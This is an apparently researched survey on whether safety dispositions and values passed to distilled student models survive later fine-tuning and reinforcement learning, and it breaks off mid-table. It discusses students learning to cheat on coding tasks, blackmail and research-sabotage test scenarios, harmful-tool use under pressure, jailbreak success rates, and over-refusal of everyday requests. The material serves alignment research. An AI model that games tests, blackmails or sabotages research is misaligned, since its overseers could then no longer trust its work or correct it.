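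The 32B models also differed in how much they improved. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, RLVR raised the score from 81.6% to 82.2%, while OpenThinker reached 93.2%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, RLVR raised the score from 13.3% to 16.7%, while OpenThinker reached 60.0%. Because the RLVR gains were so small, they are weak evidence about training that takes a student well past its teacher. Some of the 7B models improved a lot with little or no increase in harm. For example, Qwen2.5-7B went from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH500, but it was a base model, without the safety training that a student is supposed to keep.

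### Whether the bound explains the result

Cho and colleagues used a β of 0.0001 for their 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. Even at the larger value, a divergence of 5 nats subtracts only 0.005 from a reward of 1. A passing answer has weight exp(1000) at that β, so the optimum contains almost no failing answers.

The worst-case bound is weak at that size. When p* is the reference model restricted to its passing answers, the χ² divergence equals 1/q − 1, where q is the reference model's pass rate. At a pass rate of 90%, the bound allows safety to change by 0.33. At 50%, it allows a change of 1, the largest possible for any rate. On the hard coding tasks above, where the student passes 14.5% of the time, the bound is 2.4, so it excludes no possible change.

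Something else must have kept the refusals fairly steady. One possible reason is that the researchers stopped training well short of the optimum. Another is that the training prompts were maths problems, not harmful requests. The formula treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change on a prompt that never appears in training, whatever the value of β. By the same logic, SFT on maths shouldn't affect refusals either, yet it raised harmful answers by 15 and 34 percentage points. The formula leaves out the fact that a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one kind of prompt affects its answers to others.

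The honesty example is different because the student can act honestly or dishonestly on the training prompts themselves. A student could keep nearly all its refusals, as Cho and colleagues' models did, and still learn to cheat at coding.

### Why training on fixed examples drifts more

The two methods probably differ in how much they change unrelated dispositions because they reinforce different things. RLVR adjusts how often the model gives answers it could already give. SFT raises the probability of every token in the example answers, including tokens that have nothing to do with correctness. If the example answers open with "Alright, let me think" and the student model never would, SFT trains it to change its style along with its mathematics.

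*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves that later training can cause forgetting even when every example is correct. In the paper's simplified classifier, several outputs are equally right, but the training examples favour some of them. Fitting that preference shifts the boundary between right and wrong outputs on earlier tasks. Exact reinforcement learning from an even starting point avoids the problem because it treats all right outputs alike. The proof covers only a linear model that produces a single token, so it suggests a plausible mechanism for forgetting in large language models but does not demonstrate it.

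Training on text in the model's own style is not enough to prevent the drift. Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B write answers to a broad set of chat prompts, then fine-tuned the same model on those answers. On average the answers matched the model's probabilities exactly, so in principle the model had nothing to learn from them. But the training made it worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate, the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights.

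The company suggests this happens because any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true probabilities. The first update moves the model a little, so the saved answers no longer quite match it, and the errors build up. For example, if the dataset contains one answer to a prompt, the loss is lowest when the model always gives that answer, even though the model that wrote it would have given many others.

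A developer might mix the student's own earlier answers into SFT to try to preserve its dispositions, including its values, but this may be less safe than it seems. Thinking Machines found that a model's own answers preserved its chat behaviour better than answers from a larger model in the same family, but no proportion of them preserved it fully.

### Experiments on forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two kinds of training directly. They took four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained each on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. For SFT, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the example answers, and the researchers kept only correct ones. After each run, they measured the gain on the trained task and the average drop on five others, two of which were safety tests.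 In percentage points, the larger models' results were:

| Trained task | Method | Llama 8B gain | Llama 8B drop | Qwen 7B gain | Qwen 7B drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 5.6 |
| Instruction following | GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| General knowledge | SFT | 11.1 | 38.5 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| General knowledge | GRPO | 14.6 | −0.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Countdown | SFT | 25.5 | 36.4 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
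| Countdown | GRPO | 60.4 | −0.5 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Models trained with reinforcement learning usually learned as much or more and forgot almost nothing. The KL penalty was not the main reason, since removing it gave similar results in every case except the Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little.

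Forgetting depended on how recently the model had written its training text. SFT on correct answers from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, in line with the Thinking Machines test. When the researchers had the current model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and did as well on the trained task as with ordinary SFT. So a developer may not need full reinforcement learning to get most of the protection against forgetting.

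Chen and colleagues explain the advantage with a simulation that has two probability peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Training on outside examples drew probability away from the old peak to cover the new task, while on-policy training moved the new peak into place and left the old one mostly intact. But when the new task started out further away, on-policy training also caused some forgetting. If real models behave the same way, the protection would be weakest on tasks far beyond what the teacher could do.

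Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, and also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They measured the language models' forgetting on six standard benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding. At similar scores on the new task, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty left the old skills nearly unchanged, while SFT weakened them considerably. Larger models trained with SFT, up to 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping old skills.

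To see why, the researchers built a small image task in which a network sees a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit that is also even or also odd. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. One version of SFT taught the network to answer 0 for every even digit, while reinforcement learning let it keep whatever mix of even digits it already tended to give. The researchers then tested how well the network still recognised pictures of clothing, which it had learned earlier.

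Forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the new task, regardless of training method. A simple curve fitted to the points accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit task and 71% in the language models. In the digit task, the researchers could also calculate which set of entirely correct labels would change the network least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from ending up close to the original network, which other methods can also do.

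### How firm the explanation is

Later work supports the finding that reinforcement learning forgets less than ordinary SFT, but it doesn't support all of the proposed reasons. Across Chen and colleagues' smaller models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* used a different measure of drift and found almost identical values after damaging SFT (0.01093) and on-policy distillation (0.01092), although the SFT model kept 83% of its earlier performance and the distilled model kept 95%. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) suggests also examining the network's internal circuits. In a 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits behind earlier skills but learned the new task more slowly.

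The sharpest disagreement comes from *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), which compared forms of distillation while holding the loss and learning rate constant. Training on text written by the student did not consistently reduce forgetting, and off-policy distillation caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every matched comparison. The learning rate had a much larger effect than the source of the text. With forward KL and a low learning rate, the student reached top performance without losing earlier skills. Chen and colleagues had also found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but their models learned the task less well.

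The results may be compatible. In distillation, the teacher can supply probabilities for many possible tokens at each step, so the student isn't pushed towards a single sampled wording. SFT on plain text supplies only one token per step, and at a low learning rate the model may learn too slowly from it. A small experiment by the blogger nrehiew, in *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, also suggests that the form of training matters. Two teachers learned to fix bugs while changing as little code as possible. On general programming, the SFT teacher scored 0.286 and the reinforcement learning teacher scored 0.320. Their on-policy students scored 0.297 and 0.314, so distillation roughly halved the gap.

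These experiments mostly measure skills. Chen and colleagues included safety tests, but averaged the scores with those for knowledge and reasoning. A model that keeps its general knowledge after training on puzzles has probably kept many of its habits too, but none of these experiments tests whether it stays honest when honesty lowers its reward.

### When the nearest solution is dishonest

The theory in *RL's Razor* gives a reason to expect that later training won't change a disposition it never mentions. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty converges to the model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model among those that always pass. Real networks don't meet the conditions exactly, but they think the same bias toward the starting model explains their results.

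In the hard coding example, a model can pass every time in several ways. If it keeps only one group of the starting model's answers, in their original proportions, its divergence from the starting model is −ln(p), where p is the group's original probability.

| Answers the student keeps | Original share of attempts | Divergence (nats) | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every passing answer | 14.5% | 1.93 | 31% |
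| Only cheating answers | 10% | 2.30 | 0% |
| Only honest passing answers | 4.5% | 3.10 | 100% |

The nearest solution has 31% honesty, the same figure the tilting formula gives as β approaches 0. The fully honest solution is the furthest of the three. A bias towards small changes therefore protects dispositions unrelated to the task, such as refusing harmful requests when the training is on maths, but it gives much less protection to a disposition that lowers reward.

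SFT on honest solutions from another source could teach the student to solve these tasks honestly, but with more risk to its other dispositions. Rewarding only honest attempts that pass would make the fully honest solution the nearest one, and the student could still learn from its own answers. This requires a checker that can recognise cheating on tasks the teacher could rarely solve.

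## Experiments that train a distilled student further

Two experiments from October 2026 come closest to showing whether inherited values survive later training. Shang and colleagues distilled refusals into students and then trained the students on mathematics. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) distilled a willingness or reluctance to risk harming people into students and then gave them alignment training.

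### Refusals after mathematics training

Shang and colleagues used SafeLM-1.7B as their teacher. Its developers trained it for safety during pre-training by rewriting moderately unsafe web pages in safer terms and turning the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. SafeLM reliably refuses harmful requests, but even after instruction training it scores only slightly above chance on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. It gets 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing would give about 25%, and 21.1% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing would give about 20%.

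The main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, a model of the same size and family with ordinary pre-training. Its training minimised

0.7 × KL(student || teacher) + 0.3 × (loss on instruction examples)

The student wrote its own answers to safety prompts, and the reverse KL term compared its 16 most probable tokens at each step with the teacher's probabilities. The other term, which the researchers call a utility loss, preserved the student's general skills by training it on fixed example answers. Those examples included two safety datasets, so they also taught the student to refuse. The right comparison is therefore a student trained on the same examples without distillation.

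The researchers then fine-tuned every model for one pass through GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school mathematics problems with worked answers. They measured the ASR on four sets of harmful requests and averaged the results:

| 1.7B model | ASR before maths training | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, after ordinary safety post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student with ordinary safety post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% |
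| Student distilled on-policy from SafeLM | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Student distilled off-policy from SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student distilled on-policy from a teacher with ordinary safety post-training | 1.78% | 15.82% |

The teacher was an earlier version of the SafeLM in the table, taken before safety post-training.

Before the maths training, the ASRs of the two students distilled from SafeLM were based on only two harmful answers from the on-policy student and four from the off-policy student. Afterwards, the off-policy student's ASR was three times the on-policy student's, a difference that a developer could not have predicted from the first measurement. The off-policy student also ended up slightly less safe than the student with no distillation, although it had started out safer.

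### What made the refusals last

On-policy training alone did not make the student's refusals durable. When the teacher had been made safe by ordinary post-training, the on-policy student lost its refusals as readily as the other students. This suggests that a student can inherit how durable a disposition is as well as the disposition itself, and that a teacher can't pass on safety more durable than its own.

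The advantage of on-policy over off-policy distillation is harder to interpret because Shang and colleagues changed two things at once. The on-policy student learned from its own text with reverse KL, while the off-policy student learned from the teacher's text with forward KL. They argue that only on-policy training corrects the mistakes the student itself would make. To support this, they looked at places where the original SmolLM2 had written harmful words. On-policy distillation lowered the probability of those words almost as far as in SafeLM, and much further than off-policy distillation did. That fits their explanation, but the direction of the KL divergence could also have contributed.

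The instruction examples also seem to have helped the disposition last. When the researchers removed them from the 3-billion-parameter student's training, later maths training raised its ASR by 13.49 points instead of 9.87, and its general ability was lower. A developer who wants a durable disposition may need to teach it in more than one way.

The results also appear to come from a single training run per model. The gap between 5% and 15% is large, but it is not known how much it would change with another random seed. Feng and colleagues' repeated runs ended far apart, so a replication with several runs would be valuable.

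### Larger students and harmful data

Shang and colleagues also distilled SafeLM into two larger Llama models, which split text into tokens differently. SafeLM treats "ammonium" as one token, while Llama splits it into "ammon" and "ium". The GOLD method groups tokens that cover the same text and combines their probabilities before comparing the models. An older method, ULD, pairs tokens by position, so the pairs stop matching after the first word that the models split differently.

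| Student | Training | ASR before maths training | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | Ordinary safety post-training | 0.55% | 18.74% |
| Llama 3B | Distillation with ULD | 1.05% | 23.58% |
| Llama 3B | Distillation with GOLD | 1.70% | 11.57% |
| Llama 8B | Ordinary safety post-training | 0.47% | 16.66% |
| Llama 8B | Distillation with GOLD | 0.44% | 11.86% |

Among the 3B students, the one that was least safe before the maths training was the safest afterwards, so a developer who chose by the earlier results would have picked the wrong one. However, the benefit of distillation was smaller than in the 1.7B student, and it wasn't uniform. On JailbreakBench, one of the four tests, the distilled 8B student ended with an attack success rate of 18%, compared with 15% for the undistilled one.

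The same pattern appeared in a 3B Qwen vision-language model. After safety training, a version distilled from SafeLM and a version without distillation both had an ASR of 0%. Fine-tuning on science questions then raised the ASR to 8.82% in the distilled version and 33.26% in the other.

Shang and colleagues also tested the 1.7B student's resistance to harmful data by replacing part of the maths data with harmful questions and answers. They used a different set of test questions for this experiment. With no harmful data, the on-policy student's ASR after training was 21.4%, compared with 38.4% for the student with ordinary safety post-training. When 10% of the examples were harmful, the figures were 51.0% and 57.4%. At 20% and above, the distilled student had no clear advantage. Its teacher, SafeLM, had an ASR of only 23.2% at 20% and 40.8% at 40%, so the student had inherited only part of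 the teacher's resistance.

After pure maths training, the same student complied with about 5% of harmful requests on one group of tests and 21% on another. The comparison between students holds on both groups, but neither number is a general measure of how safe the student is, and the same caution applies to the main table.

This is the closest published test of the coding student's situation, but it is a mild one, with one teacher, one disposition, one short round of SFT and no reinforcement learning. The students were already more capable than SafeLM before the maths training, and the researchers measured general ability only at that point, so the results don't show how much the training improved them. Training on school mathematics also doesn't reward a model for complying with harmful requests. Months of reinforcement learning on tasks that reward dishonesty could weaken a disposition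 much more.

### Dispositions carried by ordinary answers

Tang and Yen studied whether a model will accept a risk to people to reach a goal, which is a disposition closer to a value. They made opposed teachers by training Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios. One begins, in effect, "When a change carries a two per cent chance of injury, I". The harm-avoiding teacher learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, and the harm-accepting teacher learned to go ahead. During this training, the researchers pushed each teacher's internal activations towards the opposite ending so that it had to learn its own ending more robustly.

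The disposition was measured with ManagerBench, in which a model makes business decisions. In one scenario, faster routes would halve delivery times but carry a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. The harm-avoidance rate is the share of such scenarios in which the model chooses the safe option. It was 50.6% for the original Qwen3-32B, 24.9% for the harm-accepting teacher and 56.3% for the harm-avoiding teacher. The teachers did not differ significantly from the original in general ability or in how often they refused harmful requests.

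The teachers then answered science and reasoning questions that had nothing to do with safety. Tang and Yen kept only the 6,943 questions that every teacher could answer correctly, and trained students with different base models on each teacher's correct answers. The students' harm-avoidance rates were:

| Student | Before distillation | After harm-accepting teacher | After original Qwen3-32B | After harm-avoiding teacher |
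|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 18.9% | 25.1% | 34.2% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

For every student model, the students' rates ranked in the same order as their teachers' rates. Students also tended to move towards their teacher's rate, so even the harm-accepting teacher could make a reckless student slightly more careful. Repeating the training with two more random seeds changed the size of the effect but not its direction. Across the three runs, students of the opposed teachers ended between 18.7 and 27.7 points apart when the student was Qwen2.5-7B, and between 16.7 and 23.5 points apart when it was Granite.

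The effect depends on the models. It was weaker when the researchers built the teachers from a Mistral model instead, and Granite students of teachers with opposed dispositions were almost identical. The students' refusal rates did not consistently follow their teachers' dispositions, so a developer who tested only refusals would have missed the change.

Tang and Yen investigated how correct answers to physics questions could carry an attitude to injuries. They looked for places where the two teachers, given the same text so far, would choose different next tokens. These "divergence tokens" made up about 2% of each teacher's answers and were mostly ordinary words and punctuation, such as "how" and "rather" for the harm-accepting teacher and "hold" and "outcome" for the harm-avoiding one. Leaving them out of the training loss cut the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B and from 23.5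 to 9.5 in Granite, while leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't reduce it consistently. Much of the disposition was therefore transmitted through a few token choices that a person reading the answers would not notice. Having another model paraphrase the answers did not remove the effect.

On-policy distillation also passed on the disposition, even though the students were never trained on text written by a teacher. The gap between students of the opposed teachers averaged 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite, much smaller than in off-policy training. But the on-policy runs used a tenth of the off-policy learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show that on-policy distillation transfers dispositions less well.

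These results also matter for later capability training, because developers often raise a student's skills with worked answers from another, more capable model. Those answers may shift the student's dispositions towards that model's, even if every answer is correct and none mentions safety. In Tang and Yen's experiment, replacing half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with answers from the original Qwen3-32B raised the Qwen2.5-7B student's harm avoidance from 31.0% to 47.4%. They did not test training on one teacher followed by training on another.

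### Alignment training after distillation

Tang and Yen then tried to remove the harm-accepting teacher's influence by giving its students one of three kinds of further training. For comparison, they did the same with students of the original Qwen3-32B.

Two used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The pairs in "general" DPO came from a standard safety dataset, and those in "targeted" DPO were decisions like the ones in ManagerBench. The third kind, safety SFT, trained the students on 5,000 answers to the same prompts as general DPO. The harm-avoidance rates were:

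| Student | Further training | From original Qwen3-32B | From harm-accepting teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.6% | 31.0% | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General DPO | 52.1% | 39.3% | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Targeted DPO | 54.0% | 38.9% | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety SFT | 3.1% | 3.5% | −0.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 44.7% | 28.1% | 16.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | General DPO | 72.5% | 65.5% | 7.0 |
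| Granite-4.1-8B | Targeted DPO | 62.6% | 55.0% | 7.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Safety SFT | 7.6% | 4.1% | 3.5 |

DPO made all the students more careful, but the teacher's influence remained. In Qwen2.5-7B, general DPO reduced the gap between students from 14.6 to 12.8 points. A change that small could easily be chance, since harm avoidance sometimes differed by 4 to 9 points between seeds of the same student. In Granite, the gap shrank by more than half. After DPO, the harm-accepting teacher's Granite student scored well above the other student's starting level of harm avoidance, which would be a good outcome for a developer who cares more about the final level of safety than about where it came from.

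Safety SFT almost closed the gap by destroying harm avoidance in both groups. In control scenarios where only property was at risk, the students still chose the practical option at least 99% of the time, so they seem to have learned to pursue the goal regardless of harm, rather than simply stopped giving usable answers. They also became less accurate on knowledge questions and complied with more harmful requests. The experiment shows that training on "safety" data can wipe out a safety disposition. It does not show that SFT is inherently worse than DPO, because SFT used a peak learning rate 20 times higher, which may partly explain the results.

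Results on PropensityBench give a reason to doubt the improvement from DPO. The benchmark puts a model under pressure and offers it a harmful tool, sometimes under an alarming name and sometimes under a bland one. For the Granite student distilled from the harm-accepting teacher, general DPO cut use of the tool from 74.7% to 26.4% of scenarios when the name was alarming, but only from 86.4% to 70.4% when it was bland. Much of what the student learned may therefore have been to avoid tools that sound dangerous. The 26.4% may also be too low, because the student left more than half of the scenarios unfinished and the benchmark counts those as safe.

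### Comparing the two experiments

Shang and colleagues' students began with nearly the same behaviour and diverged under later training, while Tang and Yen's students began with different behaviour and kept at least part of the difference. Both results are evidence that a student's origins can still affect it after its developer has trained it on something else. However, only Shang and colleagues used later training meant to teach a skill. Tang and Yen trained for safety, so we can't tell from their result how much of the disposition months of training on coding would remove.

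In other respects, Tang and Yen's experiment is better controlled. Their teachers came from one model, answered the same questions and differed mainly in one disposition, and the researchers repeated some of the distillation runs. However, they followed only off-policy students through alignment training, and none taught by the harm-avoiding teacher. Nobody has yet tested whether the extra caution those students inherited would last, though their case is the most similar to a developer trying to preserve good values.

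There is some reason to expect the distilled disposition to be fragile. Tang and Yen's teachers acquired their dispositions from 22 scenarios after pre-training, and in Shang and colleagues' experiment the safety of a post-trained teacher did not last in its student. But refusing harmful requests and weighing risks to people seem to be partly separate behaviours, so they may weaken at different rates. Fine-tuning Tang and Yen's existing students on GSM8K and running ManagerBench again would be an easy way to test whether the disposition lasts.

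### Students that learn only the style

Both experiments began with a student that had already acquired the disposition, but *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) describes a failed attempt to teach small models to check their work, admit uncertainty and respond to corrections. Several larger models took turns writing and criticising the training answers, and Sadasivan trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on 1,085 of them.

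The student's initial gains came from faults in the evaluation. Its score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 14.6% to 29.9%, but the test had cut off every answer at 512 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the original model scored 36.0% and the student 28.0%. A model acting as judge also rated the student far better at handling uncertainty, but the judge's instructions had led it to treat cautious phrases as evidence of good judgement. When it graded both models in the same way, the original scored 12.39 out of 25 and the student 12.07.

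The most informative test gave each model a correction after a wrong first answer. The original model recovered in 10.5% of cases and the trained student in 7.5%. The student had learned to write phrases such as "let me reconsider" but had not become better at correcting its answers. Sadasivan suggests that style was easier to learn because it was the same in every training answer, while the content varied. Similarly, a Gemma model with about 2.3 billion parameters, trained on answers about French cooking, adopted the teachers' manner but included fewer of the required facts than before training, although the training answers had contained them.

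This kind of failure could mislead a study of whether dispositions survive. Suppose a judge credits a newly distilled student with humility because it hedges, and later maths training makes its answers terser. The judge would then report that the student had lost its humility, when it had only ever learned the phrases. The test should measure something that hedging phrases alone can't produce, such as whether the student corrects errors or whether it hedges more when its answers are wrong.

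The negative result covers only models up to 2.3 billion parameters that learned from fixed text. It also doesn't rule out small models learning such behaviour from examples, since Feng and colleagues' model learned to admit failed attempts at arithmetic puzzles. A model can check its answers to those puzzles, and Sadasivan calls training on checkable outcomes the most promising approach left to try.

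### Safety lost during distillation itself

Distillation can also remove good behaviour that a student already had. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) started with three small models that already refused most harmful requests. They distilled each from a larger model in the same family, using about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Half of the loss came from matching the teacher's probabilities and half from matching fixed reference answers.

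They compared two ways of formatting the training text. The chat format includes the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, and the plain format leaves them out. All the models used the chat format during testing. The largest increase in ASR for each model was:

| Student | Safety test | ASR before | After plain-format distillation | After chat-format distillation |
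|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

The teachers were safety-trained, but imitating them on harmless prompts did not protect the students' refusals. Fine-tuning Gemma on the same data without a teacher gave a similar ASR of 53.2% on SORRY-Bench with the chat format, so the teacher's probabilities had added almost no protection.

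Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the damage, but their follow-up makes this doubtful. When the Gemma student used the chat format and its teacher used the plain format, the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3%. It reached 51.4% only when both used the chat format. Llama's HarmBench results were also much worse when the formats matched, whichever format it was. Matching formats may make the distillation more effective, increasing both its benefits and its harms.

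Distillation can make students easier to jailbreak even when it includes harmful prompts. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, students learned from o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The jailbreak success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% in Gemma and from 5.7% to 8.3% in Qwen, while a small rise in Llama was not statistically significant. An automated judge classed about a third of o1-mini's answers as borderline, meaning they handled a dangerous subject carefully instead of simply refusing. Removing these answers lowered the jailbreak rate for two of the students. The teacher's judgement about how much to say was apparently harder to imitate than a flat refusal.

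Fine-tuning can also make larger models less safe. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning existing Llama and Qwen models on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that, for the 70-billion-parameter Llama student, this fine-tuning raised the success rate of one type of attack from 7.9% to 58.6%. Some of the other students became safer under the same attack, and others hardly changed. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the teacher was trained by reinforcement learning with a dedicated safety reward, but DeepSeek documents no such training for the students.

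### Reinforcement learning on distilled students

A brief search of recent preprints found no experiment that used reinforcement learning to improve a distilled student's capabilities and measured its values before and after. Cho and colleagues measured safety before and after RLVR, but none of their starting models was a student distilled from a safe teacher.

*COSMO-RL* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to the 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill Llama model and measured its safety before and after. The rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 21.8% to 0.5%. Because the method rewards safety as well as skill, this result shows that reinforcement learning can make a distilled student safer when safety is one of the training goals, but not whether safety survives training for capability alone.

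Other experiments have the right training stages but measure only skill. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* describes 24 reinforcement learning runs on an arithmetic puzzle, each starting from a distilled 1-billion-parameter student, and reports how often the answers were correct. The most thorough comparison is by Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RL Starts before RL*. They prepared an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student in different ways and then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. Average scores on eight reasoning tests were:

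| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 51.9% |
| SFT on the teacher's answers | 37.8% | 47.5% |
| On-policy distillation | 37.0% | 59.2% |

The three versions had nearly equal scores at first, and the one with the highest initial score ended with the lowest. Shang and colleagues found a similar pattern for refusals. For both capability and refusals, a test taken right after distillation can be a poor predictor of how a student will respond to further training.

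Dong and colleagues offer a possible reason. The SFT student's top choice of token matched the teacher's slightly more often than the distilled student's did, but the SFT student gave the alternatives much less probability. Its entropy on a list of words common in reasoning was 0.24, compared with 1.05 for the distilled student, so reinforcement learning had fewer alternatives to work with. The same could be true of values, although more varied behavior can also include occasional cheating, which training may reinforce instead.

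The direction of the KL divergence also affected how much the student gained from reinforcement learning. In a vision-language version of the experiment, the student distilled with reverse KL scored 60.7% before reinforcement learning and 63.0% after it. The student distilled with forward KL started lower, at 60.2%, but finished higher, at 64.9%. A developer who wants the most capable successor might therefore choose forward KL without knowing whether it makes the teacher's values more or less likely to last. Testing honesty before and after reinforcement learning in an experiment like this would begin to answer that question.

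## Reinforcement learning after a model has been given values

Several teams have used written documents, example answers or reinforcement learning, rather than distillation, to teach a model values, and then trained it further. These experiments are indirect evidence about distilled students, but some use larger models and more realistic training than the distillation experiments do.

The two best-known results seem to conflict. OpenAI trained a model on stories about well-behaved AIs and found little benefit after reasoning training. Anthropic trained a model in a similar way, and it was still better behaved after reinforcement learning. Three differences between experiments explain much of the disagreement: whether the later training rewards or discourages behaviour that fits the value, how broadly the developers taught the value, and how much the tests differ from the training.

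### A lead that faded and a lead that lasted

In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), Korbak, Raymond and colleagues made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which a fictional AI has a chance to misbehave and doesn't take it, and another on the same number of documents in which the AI does misbehave. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without any safety training that could have hidden the documents' influence. The three versions ended up about equally capable.

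On multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs, which closely resembled the scenarios in the documents, the version trained on good behaviour scored highest and the one trained on misbehaviour scored lowest, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook. On most of the seven chat tests, the two versions trained on documents scored about the same. The good-behaviour version did better in a scenario with a strong incentive to blackmail someone, but the misbehaviour version did better on a broad test of concern for human well-being. On tests where the model works as an agent, including coding problems it can pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

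The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which found that their effects weakened but persisted through post-training. OpenAI's multiple-choice results agree with this, although the differences were smaller. The chat and agent results are harder to interpret. The reasoning training may have eroded the effects, or stories about fictional AIs may never have taught the model much about how to act as an agent itself, leaving little to erode. Both versions trained on documents scored at least as well as the third version on every chat test. The researchers suggest that training on stories about AI misbehaviour, however they end, makes the subject more salient to the model.

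In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) also used documents. Some discussed the constitution, Anthropic's written account of how its Claude models should behave, and others were stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment without reinforcement learning, a large set of these documents cut a model's blackmail rate in a test scenario from 65% to 19%.

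To find out whether such gains last, the researchers prepared four versions of a Claude Haiku-class model, one of Anthropic's small models. The control had only SFT on general chat and agent tasks. The other three were first trained on the constitutional documents. One of them then had the same general SFT, another was trained on examples of harmless behaviour, and the third on answers to questions about the model's values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning. The control became better aligned, but the versions that were better aligned at the start remained ahead of it, both in scenarios such as blackmail and research sabotage and on questions about the constitution.

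However, this reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, and Kutasov and colleagues chose the training environments most likely to reduce misbehaviour. Their result shows that a good starting point still helps after ordinary safety training. Nobody put the four versions through capability training alone, so the result does not show that the values would last through months of training on code. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

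### Rewards that favour the value

Reinforcement learning can also train values and skills together. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They generated realistic conversations that each call for one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction or caution about irreversible harm, in areas ranging from medicine to engineering. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's standard mix made up the other 95%. The control model used the same amount of compute on the standard mix alone.

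The model with the added conversations did better than the control on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health advice that were separate from its training. Its average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The model lost no measured skill, and it scored 30.5% on a software engineering test, compared with 23.4% for the control. It became somewhat more cautious, refusing 2.7% of everyday requests instead of 1.5%.

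Two further runs help explain the gain. In the first, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and the improvement disappeared, so the reward evidently mattered more than the subject of the conversations. In the second, they used only conversations about health, and the model still avoided cheating on impossible coding tasks 40.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the control.

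This suggests that the coding student's developer could reserve a small share of the reinforcement learning for tasks that reward candour, instead of hoping that the inherited candour lasts through training that never rewards it. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not start with a model whose values came from a teacher, so their experiment doesn't show how well this would preserve an existing disposition.

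They also tested whether the trained values would resist a deliberate attack. They fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Test | Fall in a model that had no reinforcement learning | Fall in the model rewarded for beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
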